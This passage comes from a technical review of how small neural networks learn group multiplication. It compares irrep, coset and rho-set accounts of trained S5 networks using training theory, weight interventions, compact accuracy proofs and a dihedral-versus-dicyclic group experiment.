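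To find out which irreps this solution contains on S₅, we can start with a single neuron. Call its two inputs x and y and its weight functions l, r and u, as before. Its output for candidate z is u(z)·[l(x) + r(y)]². The squares l(x)² and r(y)² each depend on only one input, so on average they favour no answer. Only the product 2·l(x)·r(y) can favour z = xy. The neuron's usefulness is therefore:

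```
Ω  =  average over all x, y of   l(x) · r(y) · u(xy)          (l, r and u with their means removed)

   =  Σ_ρ  d_ρ · tr[ U_ρ* R_ρ L_ρ ]                            ρ not trivial
```

L, R and U are the Fourier coefficients of l, r and u, with one matrix for each irrep, and the star marks the conjugate transpose. He et al. use Ω in their theory of training. They show that if l, r and u have length 1 and use only one real irrep, Ω is at most a constant divided by √d. A neuron can therefore reach a larger Ω with a lower-dimensional irrep.

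Now suppose that a network distributes a fixed total strength over such neurons, with a share w_ρ for each irrep. (A neuron's strength grows as the cube of its weights.) We can relabel x as gxh⁻¹, y as hyk⁻¹ and z as gzk⁻¹ without making any correct answer wrong. Averaging the network over all these relabellings can't reduce its margin, and it turns the scores into a sum of characters. If each neuron is as useful as possible, the lead over a wrong candidate with g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is, apart from a constant factor:

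```
lead(g)  =  Σ_ρ  (w_ρ / √d_ρ) · (1 − χ_ρ(g) / d_ρ)
```

The best network makes the smallest of these leads as large as possible. On S₅, only one choice of shares does this. It gives each of the six non-trivial irreps a share proportional to d^(5/2), and every wrong candidate then has the same score.

| Irrep of S₅ | Best share of the strength | Smallest lead if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.4% | 0 |
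| Standard | 12.1% | 0.250 |
| Standard-sign | 12.1% | 0.375 |
| 5d_a and 5d_b | 21.1% each | 0.358 |
| 6d | 33.3% | 0.340 |
| All six, with these shares | 100% | 0.453 |

Trained networks differ greatly from the optimum. They usually have two key irreps, and the irrep with the largest share in the optimum never appears. The most common pair is sign and standard, whose best combination has a lead of 0.353, or 78% of the maximum. Standard-sign alone reaches 0.375, so maximizing the lead would not favor that pair even in a network restricted to one or two irreps. The optimum also can't explain variation between runs, because its shares are the same for every seed.

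This theory therefore explains the structure of the neurons better than it explains which irreps the network learns. Part of the reason may be that the calculation assumes squaring neurons and doesn't carry over to ReLUs. Training may also stop short of the maximum-margin solution. Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem that networks trained with cross-entropy attain the maximum margin as weight decay goes to zero, but real runs have a fixed weight decay and a finite length.

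Wu and colleagues also found that the S₅ networks whose standard neurons did not share the vector *a* tended to have higher loss and larger weights. They suggest that these networks settled in a poor local minimum by chance. If chance can determine how well a circuit forms, it may also determine which irreps the circuit uses.

### How a neuron settles on one irrep

He and colleagues follow the training of their squaring networks from random initialization. In the first stage, each neuron's strength stays fixed at a small value, and only the directions of l, r and u, represented as unit vectors, change. In the second stage, the directions stay fixed and the strengths grow.

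While the strengths are small, the network gives all candidates almost the same probability. He and colleagues can then replace the loss with a simpler one that is a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron. Minimising it means that each neuron increases its own Ω, regardless of what the others do. For each non-trivial irrep, the matrix L changes as follows, apart from a constant factor, and R and U follow similar equations:

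```
change in L_ρ  =  R_ρ* U_ρ  −  |G| · Ω · L_ρ
```

The first term pulls L towards a product of the other two matrices, and the second keeps the length of l equal to 1. Because the first term is a product, an irrep with large matrices grows disproportionately fast, while the fixed length forces the other irreps to shrink.

These equations lead to the theorem that each neuron ends with one non-trivial irrep (or a pair of complex conjugates) and aligned rank-one matrices. Since Ω increases until the neuron stops changing, the proof examines all the points where a neuron could stop:

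1. Points with negative Ω, and those with zero Ω where only the trivial irrep is left. The differences in size between L, R and U change by a common factor, which would grow without limit if Ω stayed negative. The fixed lengths rule this out unless the differences were zero from the start. The argument for the trivial irrep also requires exactly equal sizes at the start, which has probability zero under random initialisation.
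2. Points where several irreps remain, where a matrix has rank above one, or where Ω is zero although a non-trivial irrep remains. These are saddles, from which some small change increases Ω. Only a set of starting points with zero volume leads into them.
3. Points with positive Ω, one irrep and rank-one matrices. These are the only ones left.

The theorem describes where training under the simplified loss ends up as time goes to infinity. He and colleagues show that, over any fixed period, training with the real loss stays close to the path it follows under the simplified loss if the initial strengths are small enough, but their bound on the gap grows exponentially with time.

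Their experiments on C₇ ⋊ C₃ agree with the theorem. In the 20 neurons they display, the weights concentrate on one conjugate pair of irreps. The second singular value of the matrices falls towards zero relative to the first, so the matrices approach rank one. The network reaches perfect accuracy.

The theorem doesn't determine which irrep a neuron learns. When He and colleagues trained a wide network on S₄, more neurons learned the larger irreps than the smaller ones, even though smaller irreps allow a higher Ω. They explain this by the initial weights. If l starts in a random direction, the typical squared size of L_ρ is proportional to d, so larger irreps tend to start with a larger L_ρ, and the competition amplifies this difference.

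The head start on S₄ does not carry over to the networks of 2023, which never used the largest irreps of S₅ and S₆.

The theory also predicts no preference between the standard and standard-sign irreps. For irreps with real matrices, Ω depends on the irrep only through its dimension. Exchanging the coefficients of these two irreps leaves Ω and the distribution of the initial weights unchanged, so a neuron is equally likely to learn either. In the main S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues, 119 neurons used the standard irrep and none used standard-sign. If each had learned one of the two independently with equal odds, the probability of all 119 learning standard would be 1 in 2¹¹⁹. Either something favours the standard irrep very strongly in this network, or the neurons influence which irreps the others learn.

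Results on cyclic groups suggest that neurons influence which representations other neurons learn. No frequency of C₁₁₃ has an advantage over another. He et al. prove that neurons spread evenly over all non-trivial irreps on commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the trivial one, which include C₁₁₃. If each of 128 neurons learned one of the 56 frequencies independently, a typical network would contain about 50 frequencies. Chughtai et al. found only 10 to 15 in their MLPs, even with a threshold low enough to count very faint ones.

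So the theory gives a good reason for individual neurons to specialise, but it doesn't explain why many neurons specialise in the same irrep. It predicts that a single neuron's irrep will vary between seeds, but that a wide network will use every irrep in nearly the same proportions each time. Several features of the 2023 networks could cause neurons to favour the same irrep, including the ReLU, weight decay and training on only part of the table. An incomplete ρ-set circuit may make errors that training can reduce by making more neurons specialise in the same irrep. That would give small ρ-sets an advantage, but none of these papers tests this explanation.

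### Learning irreps one at a time

In the theory in *Sequential Group Composition*, neurons influence one another. Once a network has learned an irrep, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the other neurons respond only to that remaining error.

Here the network receives a vector v for the identity element, and for every other element g it receives v with its entries rearranged by g. It is trained to output the vector for the product, with squared error as the loss. One-hot inputs are the special case where v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The vector v has a Fourier coefficient for each irrep, and these coefficients can have very different sizes.

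The theory considers networks whose initial weights shrink towards zero. Almost all neurons are then so small that they hardly affect the output. Each one turns towards directions that correlate with the remaining error, and the one with the highest correlation, called its utility, grows first. For products of two elements, the highest utility that an irrep allows is proportional to:

```
‖v̂(ρ)‖³  /  √(C · d)          C = 1 if ρ is real, 2 if it is complex
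```

The double bars stand for the largest factor by which the matrix v̂(ρ) stretches any vector. The network learns the irreps in order from the highest value to the lowest.

To prove this, the paper expands a neuron's output into products of its inputs. Only the term that contains every input can correlate with the answer, as with 2·l(x)·r(y) above. The Fourier transform splits this correlation into one part for each irrep that the network has not yet learned. Doubling the weight on an irrep more than doubles its part of the correlation, so a neuron does best by putting all its weight on the irrep with the highest value.

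The newly active neurons then reduce the loss together. If there are at least 12d³ of them, they can reproduce that irrep's part of the target exactly. This removes that part from the error, and the process starts again.

The proof assumes that the entries of v sum to zero, that each v̂(ρ) is either invertible or zero, and that no two irreps have the same value (conjugate irreps count as one). The paper also assumes, as experiments suggest, that a group of neurons becomes active at the same time and keeps to its irrep while the loss falls.

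In experiments on commutative and non-commutative groups, networks with squaring neurons learned the irreps in the predicted order. To make the steps visible, the experiments used encodings with well-separated coefficients, usually larger for the smaller irreps. The results show that changing the inputs can control the order of learning, and controlling the order is a stronger test than explaining it afterward.

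One-hot inputs remove this control. Once the mean is subtracted, every non-trivial coefficient has size 1, so only the dimension matters. On S₅, the values are 1 for the sign irrep, 0.5 for standard and standard-sign, 0.447 for the five-dimensional irreps and 0.408 for the six-dimensional one. These ties violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

The sign irrep comes first in the S₅ runs, as this theory predicts, but the timing doesn't match. In the theory, an aligned neuron grows at a rate proportional to its utility, so the standard irrep should take roughly twice as long as the sign irrep. In the main S₅ network, it took about 200 times as long. Memorisation of the training pairs may have delayed the standard irrep. This can't occur in the theory, where the network trains on every possible input.

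The paper's test of the one-hot case used D₃, the symmetries of a triangle, with products of two to five elements. The network learned the sign irrep before the two-dimensional one, and the delay between them grew for longer products. This agrees with the formula for longer products, which gives a value proportional to 1/√d for two elements, 1/d for three and 1/d² for five.

This theory favours small irreps, but it may be compatible with the S₄ result of He and colleagues, in which most neurons aligned with large ones. For one-hot inputs, the utility at the start of training equals Ω up to a constant. *Sequential Group Composition* finds the highest value of this quantity that a neuron could reach, while He and colleagues show that a neuron can settle on an irrep with a lower value. In a network whose weights can grow freely, most neurons might therefore align with large irreps, while the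 few aligned with small irreps become active first.

Neither theory explains why a network would stop after two irreps. Width may be part of the reason. By the formula in *Sequential Group Composition*, about 7,100 neurons are enough to learn all the irreps of S₅, and the 2023 networks had 128. In the paper's experiments on cyclic groups, networks that were too narrow for an exact solution often found partial ones, and their training was often unstable. The S₅ networks might also have been too narrow, but they were trained with cross-entropy, which only requires the correct answer to score well above the others, and two irreps are enough for that.

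### Do the initial weights determine the result?

If chance decides which irreps a network learns, some of it must come from the initial weights. He and colleagues prove the clearest result about this for commutative groups without self-conjugate irreps other than the trivial one. Their theorem assumes that the input and output weights start with equal strength at each frequency and that their phases are already aligned. Write α₁ and α₂ for the strengths of two frequencies in a neuron. Then, apart from a constant factor:

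```
rate of change of log(α₁ / α₂)  =  α₁ − α₂
```

The stronger frequency therefore increases its lead, and the frequency that starts strongest ends up dominant. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. In a random initial list of weights on C₁₁₃, the squared strength of the strongest of the 56 frequencies is on average about 4.6 times the mean.

In an ordinary random start, however, the phases are not aligned. A strong frequency with badly aligned phases can shrink at first while a weaker one with better phases grows. He et al. prove separately that phases align when only one frequency is present, but they don't determine which frequency wins when alignment and competition between frequencies happen together. Their experiment on C₃ × C₅ also uses the theorem's special starting conditions, so it confirms the rule under those conditions but doesn't show how often the strongest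 initial frequency would win in ordinary training.

Predicting the irreps of a whole network is harder still. On S₅, the standard irrep and standard-sign each hold 13.3% of the initial weights on average. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, each share typically varies by about 4 percentage points in either direction in a single neuron's left input function, but by only about 0.4 points over the left inputs of all 128 neurons. The total share is therefore almost the same for every seed. If the initial weights do determine which irreps survive, the outcome probably depends on how the weights of individual neurons combine.

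The choice of training pairs can matter too, but the theorems don't cover it because they assume training on the full table. An experiment could separate its effect from that of the initial weights by training one set of networks from the same initial weights on different pairs, and another set from different initial weights on the same pairs. If the networks in the first set all learned the same irreps and those in the second did not, the initial weights would be responsible.

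## How can one tell whether a claimed algorithm is the one the network runs?

A theory of training can explain a circuit only if the networks contain it. Researchers have checked the accounts of the S₅ networks by changing trained networks and predicting the effect, by turning an explanation into a proof of a network's accuracy, and by comparing groups for which the accounts imply different results. Below, x and y are the two inputs and z is a candidate answer.

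### Changing a trained network

Stander and colleagues derived several predictions from the coset account and tested them on 128 S₅ networks. The left and right embeddings store different kinds of coset, so swapping them should ruin performance. A coset neuron's output depends on whether its two inputs cancel, so reversing the signs of both should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin performance. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because the ReLU zeroes out negative mismatches. Many of the sums before the ReLU should be near zero, so random noise that raises them should do more damage than noise that lowers them.

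All these predictions came true. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group has no useful subgroups, so these networks can't be running the coset algorithm. In the table, N(m, s) stands for random noise with mean m and spread s.

| Change | S₅ accuracy | S₅ loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
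| Exchange the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
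| Noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The modular addition networks started with a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps. Every predicted effect still appeared in both sets of networks.

Most of these effects follow from the architecture. As explained earlier, the linear parts of the ReLUs cancel in a ρ-set circuit, so replacing each ReLU with an absolute value doubles the hidden layer's contribution to the logits. Reversing both signs does no harm for the same reason, since ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u and the −u terms cancel when we add up the neurons. The same cancellation happens in the integrals that describe modular addition.

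The doubling also explains the size of the drop in loss, which Stander and colleagues had counted as evidence against GCR. When a network is nearly always right, its loss is about k·e⁻ᵐ, where m is the correct answer's lead and k is the number of wrong answers tied for second place. Doubling the logits changes this to k·e⁻²ᵐ, which is the square of the old loss divided by k. For the standard character of S₅, k is 10, so a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ becomes 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. The measured value is 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The match is this close partly by luck, since both losses are averages over 128 networks, but the calculation doesn't use cosets.

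Reversing one sign makes the networks much worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 4.79 on S₅. The useful part of a neuron's output behaves roughly like the product of its two inputs. Reversing the sign of one input reverses the sign of the product, so the correct answer tends to get the lowest score instead of the highest. This reversal is exact for the sign circuit, and for modular addition when the neurons' two phases are independent.

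Exchanging the embeddings is a weak test for a different reason. It sends each embedding into the half of the hidden layer that training had fitted to the other embedding. Reversing the network's inputs would instead make it output yx, which equals xy for 5.8% of the pairs in S₅ and for every pair in modular addition. Exchanging the embeddings reduced the modular addition networks' accuracy to 3.85%, so mismatched weights are enough to cause the failure, whether or not the embeddings store cosets.

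The effect of the noise may also have a general explanation. Noise passes through a ReLU only when the neuron is active, and raising the sums activates more neurons.

Stander and colleagues say they became confident in their account only after these experiments. However, a successful prediction supports an account only to the extent that rival accounts predict a different result. Wu and colleagues conclude that a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, while a successful one is weaker evidence for it.

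A more informative intervention would target a point on which the coset and ρ-set accounts differ. In the coset account, a neuron's five values can be in any order, as long as matching cosets cancel. In the ρ-set account, all the neurons of a circuit share one vector, so their values have the same order. One such intervention would randomly reshuffle the values for each of the 25 shared cosets, using the same new order for both inputs of every neuron assigned to that coset. If the network has neurons of both signs for each coset, they would still detect every mismatch, and the network should stay accurate.

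This reshuffling would break a 25-neuron ρ-set circuit. Each of its neurons detects only positive mismatches. A wrong candidate that differs from xy by a swap causes two mismatches, and the shared order makes one positive and the other negative. After the reshuffling, both are negative a quarter of the time, so the candidate ties with the correct answer. There are ten such candidates, so the chance that none ties is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. Sign neurons could break these ties, but not ties with wrong candidates that have the correct parity.

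### Explanations that pass the same tests

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour. It distinguishes two ways to look for an explanation. Researchers can first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret it. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search for activations that are causally aligned with its intermediate results, which roughly means that changing those activations affects the output as the algorithm predicts.

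In the paper's experiments, neither method gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms were causally aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm was aligned with different parts of the network.

The dispute over S₅ clearly illustrates the alignment problem. Chughtai and colleagues found GCR's intermediate result, ρ(xy), in the hidden layer, and removing it destroyed the network's performance. But the 50-neuron coset network would pass the same two tests, so the tests can't distinguish GCR from the coset algorithm.

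However, some explanations are compatible. For example, the coset and ρ-set accounts can both be true of the same neuron. The ρ-set account specifies more of the weights, so the question is whether the extra detail is correct and whether it explains the network's accuracy.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested this with compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had applied in 2024 to networks that find the largest of four numbers. The method uses a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights, the group and an explanation of the network, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, though a bad explanation can weaken it.

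Running the network on every input is also a valid verifier, and it gives the exact accuracy without needing an explanation, but it is slow. A program that always returns zero is valid and fast but useless. A good explanation should let a verifier get close to the exact accuracy in less time than brute force.

The verifiers of Wu and colleagues work in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
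2. Calculate a lower bound on the correct answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how much of this lead the trained network could lose because its logits differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss. Their share of all inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

For example, the 25-neuron circuit described earlier gives the correct answer a logit of 10 and the next-best candidates 7.5. Suppose this circuit is the idealised network and each logit of the trained network is within 1 of its idealised value. The correct answer then has a logit of at least 9 and every other candidate at most 8.5, so the trained network must be right. If the logits could differ by 1.5, a wrong candidate might win, and the verifier wouldn't count the input even if the network answers it correctly.

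Brute force takes a number of operations proportional to m|G|³, where m is the number of neurons. For an S₅ network with 128 neurons, this is about 221 million. The verifiers reduce it to the order of m|G|², or about 1.8 million. The second step of the ρ-set verifier needs little computation because in an exact ρ-set circuit the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, so checking one input is enough.

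The third step has to consider every input, but it avoids computing all 120 logits. Write U for the output weights, h for the list of the neurons' outputs and β for the biases, with a tilde for the idealised versions. Then:

```
change in any logit  ≤   R(U − Ũ) · ‖h‖  +  R(Ũ) · ‖h − h̃‖  +  max |β − β̃|
```

Here R is the length of the longest output weight vector for any candidate. For each input, the formula requires only the lengths of two 128-dimensional vectors. It is pessimistic because it assumes that all the small errors add up in the worst possible way.

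The running time doesn't include the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues automated this search, but the clustering step that finds the ρ-sets was fragile, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the explanation with the best bound. Selecting the best one doesn't inflate the results, because the bound is valid for any explanation.

### What the proofs guaranteed

Wu and colleagues applied the method to their 100 S₅ networks, with the following average results.

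| Method | Networks | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | all 100 | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set verifier | all 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set verifier | the 55 that fit the account | 91.7% | |
| Coset verifier | all 100 | 0% | |

The ρ-set verifier was about three times as fast as brute force. This speedup is far smaller than the 120-fold reduction in the operation counts above, which ignore constant factors.

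Few individual networks had a bound near the average of 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The 55 networks that fit the account contribute the entire average, since their mean bound was 91.7% and 55% of that is 50.4%. Of these, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, so the other ten averaged between 54% and 77%. Even when a network had the right structure, its weights were sometimes too far from the ideal for a strong guarantee.

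In the remaining 45 networks, the neurons of a circuit didn't share one vector, some pairs of vectors from the ρ-set were missing, or both. Wu and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that the neurons in networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum by numerical integration, as in modular addition.

Missing pairs were more common on other groups. The ρ-set account failed for 48% of the networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅. Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent the problem on A₅ by doubling the hidden layer to 256 neurons and reducing weight decay, but this had no significant effect. A full circuit for a three-dimensional irrep of A₅ has 144 pairs, so a hidden layer of 256 neurons has room for only one circuit of this size.

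These failures revealed a problem that the successful interventions had not. All the S₅ networks had neurons that used a single irrep and were constant on cosets, so a researcher who checked only individual neurons could have concluded that the account fitted every network. Wu and colleagues discovered that it didn't when they tried to prove accuracy and failed.

They also replaced the trained weights with the idealised ones in the networks that fit the account, and the loss fell every time. By itself, this would be weaker evidence than the proofs, because removing errors from a network's intermediate results can lower its loss even if the explanation of how it computes them is wrong. For example, Chughtai and colleagues lowered the loss when they replaced their network's hidden layer with the exact entries of ρ(xy), although GCR doesn't describe how the hidden layer works.

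A tight bound is stronger evidence than a match with the network's answers alone, because the verifier compares the trained weights with those the explanation predicts. But a tight bound doesn't rule out other true descriptions of the same weights.

### Why a bound of zero does not refute an account

The coset verifier gave no guarantee for any network, but this may be due to how Wu and colleagues translated the coset account into a program rather than to the account itself. According to the account, a neuron's inputs cancel when xy is in its coset, and its output weights are lower for candidates in that coset. The account doesn't specify how large the sum of the inputs must be when xy is outside the coset, how the output weights vary among the other candidates, or what the output bias does.

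Wu and colleagues had to make these choices themselves. Their verifier replaces each neuron's input functions with their averages on the cosets, gives all candidates outside the neuron's coset the same output weight, and sets the bias to zero. It then sorts the neurons into sets by coset and, for every mismatch, uses the smallest total output that each set produces for any mismatch.

In the trained networks, the idealised lead was above zero, but the possible error in the logits was larger. Part of the problem was the bias, which was large in practice and which the coset account leaves out. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained networks without a bias, but a constant in the output weights took its place, and the verifier still gave no useful bound.

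Two exact circuits from earlier sections show how much the choices matter. The 50-neuron coset network has two neurons for each coset, which together respond to every mismatch, so the verifier finds the network's lead of 4 and guarantees 100% accuracy. The 25-neuron circuit has only one neuron for each coset, and that neuron gives no output for half of the mismatches. The smallest output is therefore zero, and the verifier cannot guarantee any accuracy. Both networks compare cosets and answer every input correctly, but the verifier fails on the smaller one because the verifier considers each coset separately, while the circuit relies on mismatches with different signs occurring together.

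Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pessimistic assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong, and that translating an informal explanation into a rigorous bound is itself an informal step. A loose bound may therefore reflect a poor translation rather than a wrong explanation, though a tight bound is still strong evidence for the explanation.

GCR is even harder to test this way. It doesn't specify the hidden layer's weights, so building an idealised network requires assumptions that Chughtai and colleagues didn't make.

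The result also depends on which quantity the verifier tries to bound. Wu and colleagues adapted their method to give an upper bound on loss instead of a lower bound on accuracy, and got no meaningful bounds. Loss depends on how far the correct answer's score is above the others, so bounding it requires a closer match between the trained and idealised networks.

### Two groups with the same characters

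One can also look for a task on which the accounts predict different results. Brook Stefanou tried this for GCR and the coset account in *Irreducible representations versus cosets* (2026). Stefanou posted the work on a forum as a first project in mechanistic interpretability and asked for feedback on its methods, so it is weaker evidence than the reviewed papers.

Stefanou argues that the published evidence can't distinguish between the accounts because it all depends on characters, and proposes training networks on two groups with the same characters but different subgroups. The experiment is sensible, but the argument overstates the problem, since the evidence that individual neurons are constant on cosets doesn't depend on characters.

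The groups are the dihedral group D₅₂ and the dicyclic group of the same size, 104 elements. In each group, 52 of the elements are the rotations r⁰ to r⁵¹. In D₅₂, the other 52 are reflections, and applying a reflection twice gives the identity. In the dicyclic group, applying any of the other 52 elements twice gives the half turn r²⁶. D₅₂ therefore has 53 subgroups with two elements, and the dicyclic group has only one.

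The two groups have identical character tables, but the matrices of their irreps differ. Each group has 25 two-dimensional irreps over the complex numbers. All 25 can be written with real entries for D₅₂, but 13 of the dicyclic group's cannot, even though their traces are real. These 13 are called quaternionic. If two networks trained in the same way treat the groups differently, the cause must be a difference between the groups that does not appear in their character tables.

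Stefanou first tested the measurements on artificial data with known answers and on a transformer trained to add modulo 113. In the transformer, three irreps held 94% of the embedding. Removing any one of them raised the loss by at least 9, while removing any other irrep raised it by less than 0.05. The characters explained only about 55% of the variance of the logits, although 98.3% of the variance depended only on the sum x + y and the candidate z. A network's logits can therefore depend almost entirely on the correct sum and the candidate without closely following the character formula.

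For the main comparison, Stefanou trained one-layer transformers with 38 seeds for each group. The last two rows of the table use the 27 seeds for which both networks generalised.

| Measurement | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that generalised | 35 of 38 | 29 of 38 |
| Average training time before generalising | about 20,000 passes | about 40,000 passes |
| Coset information beyond the learned irreps | −0.055 | −0.044 |
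| Logit variance explained by matrices beyond characters | 7.4% | 5.5% |

The clearest difference is in training. The dicyclic networks took about twice as long to generalise as the dihedral ones, and six of them never got beyond memorising. Networks with one hidden layer also learned the dihedral group faster, in about 5,600 passes compared with 16,100 for the dicyclic group. Neither account predicts training time, so this difference doesn't help to choose between them.

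The third row comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's activations to predict which coset contains xy. Stefanou subtracted from the probe's accuracy the accuracy of the same prediction made from the learned irreps alone. The average difference was slightly negative for both groups, which is the negative result for cosets mentioned earlier.

A network that runs the coset algorithm could give the same result. In the 50-neuron network for S₅, the entries of the standard irrep determine every coset that the network uses, so the cosets add no information beyond the learned irrep. Stefanou also tested only normal subgroups. A group's character table determines these, so the probe missed the difference that the two groups were chosen for.

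For the fourth row, Stefanou fitted the logits in two ways, first with all the matrix entries of ρ(xyz⁻¹) and then with only its trace, and compared how much variance they explained. If a network follows GCR exactly, its logits are a sum of traces, so the matrix entries add nothing. But they also add nothing for an exact ρ-set circuit, or for the 50-neuron coset network. The scores of both depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If we write t for xyz⁻¹, then:

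```
z = t⁻¹xy      so      x⁻¹zy⁻¹  =  x⁻¹t⁻¹x
```

For a fixed t, the right-hand side takes each conjugate of t⁻¹ equally often as x varies. A fit based on t can therefore capture only the average score over these conjugates, which the trace already captures. The positive values in the table measure how far the networks depart from exact versions of all three accounts. Fitting the entries of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) would be more useful, because they can explain more than the trace in a ρ-set circuit but not in a network that follows GCR.

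The difference between the groups in the fourth row was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), and Stefanou described this as a real null result, not one due to a small sample. But a larger version of the experiment, with 105 matched seeds, gave 6.3% for the dihedral group and 3.8% for the dicyclic one, a significant difference (p = 0.0019) in the opposite direction to Stefanou's prediction. If these values are the true averages, an experiment with 27 seeds would show a significant difference less than 40% of the time.

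Stefanou also planned to compare groups with five-dimensional irreps, where matrices and characters differ more. But a network trained on a group of order 125 reached only about 11% test accuracy after a million passes. Large irreps alone can't explain this failure, since networks trained on S₅ generalise and sometimes use five-dimensional irreps.

The dicyclic group still allows a sharper test than the probe. A network trained on it has to distinguish every element g from r²⁶g. Any subgroup with an even number of elements contains r²⁶, so a neuron that is constant on its cosets gives g and r²⁶g the same value. The only nontrivial subgroup with an odd number of elements consists of the 13 rotations r⁰, r⁴, …, r⁴⁸. Only quaternionic irreps distinguish g from r²⁶g, and the only one that is constant on this subgroup's cosets has frequency 13. A network that relied on exact cosets would therefore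 have to learn frequency 13, while one that multiplied matrices could use any of the 13 quaternionic irreps. If many dicyclic networks generalise without frequency 13, they can't be solving the task with exact cosets.
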